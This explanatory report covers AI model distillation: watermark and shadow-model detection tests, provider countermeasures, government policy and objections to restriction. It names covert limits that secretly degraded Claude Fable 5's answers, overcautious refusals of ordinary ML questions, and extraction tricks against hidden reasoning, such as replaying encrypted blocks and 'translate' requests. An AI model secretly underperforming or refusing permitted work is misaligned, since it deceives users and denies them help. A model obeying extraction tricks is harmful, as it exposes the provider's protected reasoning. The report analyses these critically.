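*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding the same short runs of tokens again. The researchers first trained two students from the same base model, one on a teacher's watermarked text and the other on the same teacher's unmarked text. Both students learned the task, so the researchers subtracted from the first student's change in parameters the part that pointed in the same direction as the second's. This left a direction that only the watermark could explain.

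They then moved the watermarked student's parameters along each direction. A small move along the watermark direction made the signal collapse, while a much larger move along the task direction left it detectable. The researchers mapped the region where the signal persists, which they call a basin, for one student and one key. It is long in the task direction and narrow in the watermark direction.

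An examiner who sees only the suspect model's answers can't measure its parameters, so the test uses a small model that belongs to the examiner, called the probe.

**Turning text into gradients.** For any prompt $x$ and response $y$, the examiner computes how the probe's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely:

$$g(x, y) = \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This gradient has one number for each of the probe's trainable parameters, and the software compresses it to 8,192 numbers. The examiner averages the gradients over the suspect's responses to about 1,900 prompts. The teacher also answers 512 other prompts under the provider's real key, and again under each of many decoy keys that the provider has never used. The examiner then averages the gradients over each key's answers. If the suspect learned from text marked with the real key, the suspect's average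 gradient should lean slightly towards the real key's average.

**Removing what all models share.** The averages are almost identical at first, because every model that solves mathematics problems writes similar text. Suppose each gradient had two numbers instead of 8,192, and the suspect's was (10, 0.3), the real key's (10, 0.2) and a decoy's (10, −0.2). Both keys point in almost the same direction as the suspect's gradient, with cosine similarities of 0.9999 and 0.9988. Without the first number, which all three share, the similarities become 1 and −1.

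To find the shared part, Chang and colleagues collected responses from 43 publicly available models that had not been trained on watermarked text. They identified the 100 directions in which these models' gradients varied most and removed them from every average. With a one-token window and a false-positive rate of 5%, this raised detection from 70% to 92%. It also made the error rate more even across keys, since the test had previously flagged around 40% of innocent cases with some keys.

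**Ranking the keys.** Finally, the examiner computes the similarity $S(k)$ between the suspect and each key $k$, and checks where the real key $k^*$ ranks among $M$ decoys:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys with } S(k) \ge S(k^*)}{M + 1}$$

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is one random key among many, and any rank is equally likely. With 999 decoys, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If four decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With only 99 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

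Preparing 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics chip, but the examiner can reuse them. Testing each new suspect model then takes about an hour and a half and requires roughly a million tokens of its text.

### What the test catches

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students for each window length. The students came from 24 models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. Each trained on 1,900 watermarked mathematics traces from the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage detected.

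| Test | False-positive rate | One-token window | Two-token window | Three-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark basins | 5% | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| Watermark basins | 1% | 86 | 78 | 65 |
| Watermark basins | 0.1% | 79 | 66 | 45 |
| Sander and colleagues' test | 5% | 71 | 52 | 20 |
| Sander and colleagues' test | 1% | 52 | 29 | 7 |
| Sander and colleagues' test | 0.1% | 29 | 12 | 1.3 |

The comparison slightly understates how well the older test can perform. An improved version gives more weight to positions where the teacher had a real choice of words. In a smaller comparison with a one-token window, this raised the older test's detection rate at the strictest setting from 28% to 60%. With a three-token window, the rate stayed at 2%, compared with 84% for the new test.

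Chang and colleagues say that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller could avoid detection only by giving up the ability it wanted. Their table supports this for the weakest students, but Qwen3-8B-Base is an exception. After distillation, it solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet the test detected it only 24% of the time with a three-token window. Detection also depended on the teacher, falling from 88% to 30% for one kind of student when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b replaced the DeepSeek model.

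The share of watermarked text in the training set matters even more for a commercial laboratory. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's traces carried the watermark. Its detection rate exceeded 90% once three quarters did. A company that mixes one provider's answers with text from other teacher models, its own models and paid writers could easily keep that provider's share below 10%.

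Detection also depends on how closely the examiner's questions match the student's training data. With a one-token window and the strictest threshold, the test detected 96% of students when it used new problems from the collection they had trained on. It detected 56% with problems from another competition collection, 3% with easier school problems, and none with programming or general conversation. Li and colleagues' results on MMLU suggested that a student can carry an ability from one subject to another, and it can do so without showing the watermark in the second subject.

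### What later training removes

According to the paper's abstract, the signal survives compression and reinforcement learning. In the paper's other experiments, two treatments removed most of it from the student's text. This table gives the percentage of students that the test detected at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a result near 5% is no better than chance.

| Treatment | One-token window | Three-token window |
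|---|---|---|
| Storing parameters with 8-bit precision | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 33 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning on unmarked code and science reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Moderate rewriting of the traces before distillation | 33 | 5 |
| Aggressive rewriting of the traces before distillation | 13 | 0 |

A distiller gives up little by using either treatment, since both improved students' scores on school mathematics problems. Further fine-tuning raised scores by 1 to 7 points, and students trained on rewritten traces scored above 77%, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the originals. A laboratory that tidies its training text and then fine-tunes on other subjects, as most would anyway, might remove the evidence of distillation without trying to.

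The result for reinforcement learning is also less reassuring than it looks, because those runs changed the students' parameters by a total distance of only 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for the fine-tuning runs. The reinforcement learning runs also improved mathematics scores by less than 3 points. Laboratories run reinforcement learning for much longer, and nobody has shown that the signal would survive it.

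Chang and colleagues argue that further fine-tuning hides the watermark in the text but leaves it in the parameters, where someone with access to them could still find it. They tested this by feeding the student the traces it was trained on, which a provider wouldn't normally have. On new prompts, the detection rate was 41 to 87 percentage points lower. They acknowledge in the paper's appendix that this shows the student has memorised those traces, not that the watermark survives in its parameters.

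### Making a watermark easier to learn

A provider could also strengthen the signal at its source. Xu and colleagues adapted antidistillation sampling, the method that picks tokens from which a student learns badly, so that it picks tokens from which a student learns the watermark well. They call the result antidistillation fingerprinting. An ordinary green list raises every green token's score by the same amount, including tokens that make no sense in the sentence. Theirs changes the score of token $v$ in proportion to

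$$q_\phi(v)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[v \text{ is green}] - G\bigr)$$

where $q_\phi(v)$ is the probability that a small proxy student gives the token, the bracketed indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and $G$ is the total probability of all green tokens. If $G$ is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets 0.2 and one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0005. The push goes to words a student might plausibly write, which it is most likely to pick up.

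On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 for the same loss of accuracy in the teacher. The method also beat the ordinary green list in conversation and programming, and it worked when the proxy and the student came from different companies. But at a p-value of 0.01, one in 100 models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs would show evidence at least as strong. In one experiment with a stronger setting, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, while Ma and colleagues measured almost 89% for the same teacher without a watermark. Xu and colleagues suggest using the method only on traffic that the provider already suspects, so the provider must first detect that traffic from accounts and prompts.

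### Comparing a suspect with models of known history

Chen and Du's test needs no watermark, so it could apply to text that a teacher wrote before its provider adopted one. They started with one small Llama model and trained 50 copies on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. These copies are shadow models, stand-ins whose training history the examiner knows. For each of 500 questions, the examiner measures how well the model being tested predicts the teacher's reasoning, then calculates how likely each group would be to produce that result. The examiner takes the ratio of the two likelihoods for each question and adds up the logarithms of these ratios to get one score for the model.

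A single question ranked a distilled model above an independent one only about two times in three. If the scores followed a bell curve and the questions were independent, the gap between the two groups would be about 0.6 standard deviations on one question and about 14 on 500 questions combined. In the experiment, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. It still flagged suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning.

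The study is a three-page conference poster, and its conditions make the examiner's job easier. The suspects shared a base model and training procedure with the shadows, and the provider knew which questions the suspects had trained on. With 50 innocent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Lowering it to 0.001 would take 999 innocent shadows, which is practical for a model with 3 billion parameters but hardly for one near the frontier. The innocent models had also learned from reference answers rather than another teacher's reasoning. A company that distilled a different reasoning model with permission might therefore look guiltier than those models did, but the poster doesn't test this.

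### Planting a phrase

Ma and colleagues, who rewrote traces so that students learned less from them, also used rewriting to plant a watermark. In 10% of the teacher's traces, they had the rewriter insert an arbitrary statement linking a secret trigger to a chosen response. To test a suspect model, the examiner gives it the trigger and checks for the response. With 20 queries, the test detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials on distilled students and gave a false alarm in at most 2% of trials on undistilled ones. With five queries, it missed the watermark in almost half of the trials on one of the three students.

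They compared their method with four others. One, which He and colleagues published in 2022, marks text by replacing words with chosen synonyms. With five queries, it flagged distilled students in 94% to 99% of trials, but it also flagged innocent models in 76% to 80%. With 20 queries, it flagged both in at least 99% of trials, so its high detection rate is poor evidence that a model was distilled. The ordinary green list detected nothing in two of the three students, but 20 answers is far less text than the million tokens that Chang and colleagues read.

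The near-zero false-alarm rate for planted phrases comes from only three models that weren't trained on the other model's outputs, with 100 trials per setting. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The method also works only if the provider shows customers its reasoning traces, and those customers will see a meaningless statement in them.

### How many accusations would be right

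Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because most models a provider might test are innocent. Suppose it tests 1,000 models, of which 50 learned from its text. If $\pi$ is the share of distilled models, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then the share of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 950 models that were not trained on the other model's outputs produce 0.95 false positives on average. The table applies the rates above, using the three-token window for the two watermark tests.

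| Test | False-positive rate | Distilled models caught | Innocent models accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark basins | 0.1% | 22.5 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Sander and colleagues' test | 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 41% |
| Watermark basins | 1% | 32.5 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Watermark basins | 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Shadow models | 2% | 50 | 19 | 72% |

The first two tests produce equally few false positives, but the older one detects so few distilled models that most of its positives are false. Relaxing the threshold to 5% nearly doubles the number of distilled models detected, but more than half of the positives are then false. The shadow models detect every distilled model in this example, but more than a quarter of their positives are still false.

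These figures are correct only if the stated false-positive rate is the real one. For watermark basins, the stated rate holds on average over all keys, but a provider has only one key. When Chang and colleagues set the threshold at 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of innocent cases and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%. Some of that spread is chance, since the worst key would have flagged about 13.5% even if every key had a real rate of 5%. If a provider expected a rate of 0.1% but its key had a real rate of 0.5%, the share of its accusations that were correct would fall from 96% to 83%. A provider should therefore test its key on many innocent models before it accuses anyone.

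The share of tested models that were distilled matters just as much. If only 5 of the 1,000 models were distilled, 69% of the accusations would be right. If the provider tested only companies whose accounts already looked suspicious, and half of them had distilled its model, 99.8% would be right. The test is therefore most useful for confirming a suspicion based on other evidence.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. In the first row, the test misses 27.5 of the 50 distilled models, so a model that tests negative still has a 2.8% chance of being distilled, down from 5% before the test.

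### What a positive result proves

A true positive in a watermark test shows that text marked with the provider's key reached the student's training data. It doesn't show who collected that text or whether anyone broke the provider's terms. The student's developer may have sent the requests itself, bought transcripts from a reseller or downloaded them from a public website, and the watermark would be the same in each case.

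The result also doesn't show how much the student improved. Chang and colleagues' students learned as much mathematics from unmarked text as from marked text, so a student can gain the ability with or without picking up the watermark.

Many uses of a teacher model would leave no watermark. A student that learns from a teacher's grades or exercises writes its own text. A developer who reconstructs hidden reasoning from summaries, as Zhang and colleagues did, trains a student mostly on the reconstructing model's words. A watermark test could therefore miss the grading and task-writing that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai and Xiaomi, even if both companies gained a great deal from it.

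### The watermark in Claude's text

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the company marks output from new models "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". The marks also cover API responses, according to a copy of the announcement in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic adds watermark to Claude generated content* (2026). Anthropic cites European Union law, which has required providers in the EU market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August.

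Chang and colleagues cite Claude's watermark as one of the deployed systems they modelled their experiments on, but they didn't test it. Whether student models inherit it in a detectable form would depend on the watermark's window and on how much of their training text came from Claude. Anthropic says the watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. It could therefore help show that a student model was trained on Claude's text, but not which account requested that text.

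Watermarks have limits as a test for distillation. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* notes that the watermark may not register in very short or narrowly factual passages, because they leave little choice of words. In the repaired sorting function, the code would probably carry less of the pattern than the explanation. Claude may also leave its watermark on text that a person wrote and asked it to translate or proofread.

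Anthropic is adding the watermark to models it released before August. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of these models may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings for sampling tokens. One of the six is Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai allegedly used for grading.

iClarified reports that the company also plans to offer a watermark detector through an API. A publisher could use it to check whether Claude wrote a submission. A distiller could also use it, to rewrite Claude's answers until the detector no longer flagged them and then train on the rewritten versions.

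The largest campaigns that Anthropic has described took place between May and July 2026, so most of the text they collected probably has no watermark. None of the five papers from 2026 reports a test on a commercial model that a provider has accused of distillation. In each, the researchers trained the distilled models themselves, so they already knew which models were distilled.

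## What a model, its provider and governments can do, and at what cost

A watermark test can confirm distillation only after a rival has trained its model. Preventing the training requires acting earlier, when someone requests or resells the text, usually without knowing who will end up with it. The model has the least information about these requests and resales, its provider has much more, and a government can combine information from several providers.

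### Refusing questions about machine learning

A model can identify the subject of a single conversation, so the obvious rule is for it to refuse questions that would help someone build a competing model.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit Claude Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing chips for machine learning. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the passage from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.

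Such a rule can keep a rival from getting explanations and engineering work, such as the help with model designs and training systems that Alibaba allegedly got from Claude. But it doesn't cover the ordinary coding and legal work that distillers allegedly collected, so it leaves open the main way a model's answers help competitors.

Refusing to explain how language models are trained hurts people who want the explanation, such as a student who asks how to divide a training run among many computers. A rival's engineers probably already know how to do that.

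### Signs within a conversation

Some distillation requests are recognisable from their text. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between tags before answering. Another laboratory told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A model can learn to decline requests to reproduce its hidden reasoning.

Honest users make similar requests, such as a pupil who asks to see the working or a bank's auditor who asks how the model arrived at a figure. The model can often help them by writing a new, short explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on short worked solutions made the student model worse, so such an explanation may be much less useful to a distiller than the trace. A short explanation isn't enough when the user needs every step, as with a proof.

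Requests to grade answers are harder to judge, because the text doesn't show whether the scores will later serve as rewards in training. A company choosing between two chatbots or an academic running an evaluation could also ask a model to score answers against a rubric. Anthropic's report doesn't estimate how often honest customers make such requests, so nobody outside the company can say how many of them a refusal would affect.

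Anthropic found the same limit in other kinds of misuse. In the dating app case, the operator's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. For advanced biology, the company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent, and that information about the account and the institution behind it is also needed. A model has even less evidence of distillation, since a good answer to an ordinary question is harmless to read.

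### Identity checks and bans

The provider can look across accounts. Anthropic may require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale, or if an account operates from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans those who fail. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, because banning only some of them achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has since banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

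An honest programmer in Tehran or Shanghai loses all access, partly because Anthropic has decided not to sell its service there. The identity check only enforces that decision. Customers elsewhere can also lose service, because distillers sometimes use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and blocking a stolen key interrupts its owner's work.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, even when Claude generates no answer. This makes it expensive to probe the safeguards repeatedly, but legitimate customers can be charged too. If the reported false-positive rate of just under 0.1% is a share of requests, a business that sends a million legitimate requests a month could have almost 1,000 of them blocked and pay for some of those. The charge would be small, but a blocked request can also halt an automated job halfway through.

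### Locking the reasoning to its conversation

Showing only a summary of the reasoning makes it harder for every customer to check an answer. Anthropic's newer restrictions mainly affect developers and respond to a particular technique. Claude's API returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these blocks, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

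Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. The check doesn't require Anthropic to guess who is a distiller, so it can't single out an honest customer by mistake, but it affects everyone who edits a conversation, whatever the reason.

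Developers' software may have legitimate reasons to edit the conversation during a long task, such as to replace old messages with a summary, insert reminders, or add a tool that the model didn't need at the start. Anthropic offers new functions for some of these edits, but developers must rewrite their software to use them. They can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

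Anthropic began with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse. On Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all API accounts. Limiting the check to new accounts spared established customers the disruption, but older accounts can still edit conversations on the first four models.

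Several recent models also accept a reasoning block only from the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller can't move a collection of transcripts to a new account after a ban. The restriction also protects honest customers, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't use another account to extract private details from the reasoning. According to Anthropic's migration guide, earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's blocks. A developer who switches to an older model mid-task therefore loses the reasoning so far.

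Anthropic estimates from its own measurements that its defences cut harvesting by 90 to 99%, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long they will hold. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. Two people familiar with the matter said the model was late, and one attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but it comes from outside the companies that built the safeguards. Z.ai had also just released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is right, the laboratory was still making progress.

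### Altering answers without telling the customer

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive measure, which is for American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the distiller gains less. This could mean giving a correct answer with a rewritten reasoning trace, or a function with a deliberate bug.

Secrecy has an advantage because an open refusal shows the sender which technique failed. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. If the failures had looked like successes, the laboratory would have had to check the quality of every response, and might have trained on bad text before it noticed. Someone who gains access with a stolen credit card also has a weak claim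 to honest service.

But the agencies also report that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. An alteration mild enough to pass those checks may barely weaken the student model, and in the published experiments a developer could often recover much of the performance lost to such defences. An honest customer who was wrongly flagged would usually have no such checks, and so would be less likely than a distiller to notice a planted fault.

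Many honest users could receive worse answers, since they had sent about half of the flagged requests in the earlier example. A customer who receives a refusal can use another model or complain, and the complaint helps the provider correct its classifier. Customers won't do either if they don't notice that an answer is subtly worse. If the answer is code for a payroll system, they may discover the problem only when payslips are wrong.

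Altered answers could also reach people who never had an account with the provider. Moonshot allegedly served Claude's replies to Kimi users, who would have received any faults planted in them. If a laboratory trained an open model on faulty code and released it, the model could write similarly faulty code for anyone who downloaded it.

Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude from giving deliberately worse answers while implying that they are its best. Separate software could make the answers worse after Claude had finished. That might satisfy the letter of the rule, but it would still deceive the customer.

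Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests how customers would react. Its limits on language-model development were meant to weaken Claude's answers invisibly, by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself, while other safeguards openly passed requests to a different model. According to Fortune (2026), open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert called the practice "appalling". Within days of the release, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible classifier. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully address the broken trust.

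WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation, but the system card lists distillation among the areas where Anthropic's intervention was visible. WinBuzzer also notes that the reversal has drawbacks, since visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may cause more false positives while the classifiers improve. The hidden limits would have affected only about three requests in 10,000, but they caused wide alarm because researchers could not tell whether the limits were behind a poor answer.

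A provider can avoid deceiving anyone by announcing an alteration and applying it to all customers, as Anthropic does with summaries and watermarks. Secret alteration is easiest to justify when the provider is almost certain it has found a distiller, but it can then ban the accounts instead. A banned laboratory starts again with new accounts, so deceiving it may delay it longer. That seems too small a gain to justify giving every customer a reason to doubt the answers. The measures Anthropic listed two days after the advisory include blocks, bans, identity checks and limits on access to reasoning, but no secret changes to answers.

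### Sharing information between companies

Governments can help because a distillation campaign may be spread over several providers and cloud companies, so no provider can solve the problem alone. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes it as a message to the heads of federal departments and agencies about campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions). The Next Web reports that the memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence on these campaigns with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

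When providers share lists of distillers, they also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a research group's payment details as a distiller's, the group may lose access to every large model at once and have no obvious place to appeal.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked other providers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, arguing that distillers will otherwise move to less protected services. This is another reason for coordination, and it is the same two-provider problem as in the worked example, where neither company achieves much by declining alone.

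### Sanctions, procurement and chips

Penalties were still mostly proposals in autumn 2026. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April, would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A House committee advanced it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" where covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to companies on the Entity List. According to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

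A public list would be based largely on records that only the providers and the government can see. A company named on it could lose foreign customers and suppliers without a chance to examine the evidence. The case for independent scrutiny is therefore stronger for a public list than for an account ban.

Other bills would shrink the market for the resulting models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", including those substantially distilled from a restricted one. Enforcing that clause would require proving what a model was trained on, and existing tests are weak when a developer has mixed data from several sources or trained the model further. Neither measure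 had become law by mid-October. The cost would fall first on American software firms that build on cheap Chinese models and sell to the government.

The measure with the most immediate effect is a Commerce Department rule that requires a licence for selling advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Guidance published on 1 December gives some operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule applies whether or not the Chinese customer has distilled anything. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far.

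Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects safeguards against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they hinder the training that follows pretraining. Limits on computing power would hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If Lambert is right that Chinese laboratories buy answers partly because they lack chips, tighter chip rules will make another company's answers more valuable to them. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House should address the link between the two policies directly.

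### The case against restricting distillation

Reuters reports that safeguards against distillation and chip rules together threaten Chinese companies' ability to build competitive models at much lower cost. If these measures succeed, people who use those models, or who pay less for American ones because the Chinese models exist, would bear part of the loss. The size of that loss depends on how much the Chinese models depend on distillation. Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation.

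Anthropic's main public answer is about safety. It argues that distilled models approach the frontier, but that their developers have released them without matching safeguards, so others could use them for cyberattacks or biological harm. This is a serious argument, but it is about how a laboratory releases a model. A laboratory that built an equally capable model without distillation and released it the same way would create the same danger. The argument also gives little reason to object to a careful company that distils a model to sell a cheaper one.

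Researchers also object to hidden reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research into reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini, and many distillation experiments needed a teacher whose full traces were visible. Safeguards can also interfere with independent testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's safeguards, of which the distillation classifier is only one, diverted some test tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores didn't measure Fable alone. Verified access for researchers would reduce these problems, although distillers already pose as researchers to gain access.

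The most common objection is that the accusers did the same thing. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books used to train Claude. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for 3 billion dollars, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works analyses statistical relationships between words and concepts and should remain lawful. In the dispute with the publishers, it argued that no company could license enough text at any price.

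A distiller could say almost the same about Claude's answers. One difference is that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas Anthropic maintains that Claude doesn't prevent the sale of the books it learned from, though many authors would dispute that. Another is that some distillers, by Anthropic's account, used false identities and stolen cards, which is wrong whatever one thinks about training data. But the book settlement also concerned how Anthropic had obtained its copies, which makes this second difference less sharp.

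The objection does not excuse stolen credentials or forwarding customers' private data without their knowledge, but it is much stronger against the claim that training on another company's output is theft in itself. Google has called distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but a Reuters article carried by Khaleej Times states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms make the customer the owner of the output, so the two companies have a better case if they allege breach of contract and deception in obtaining the accounts.
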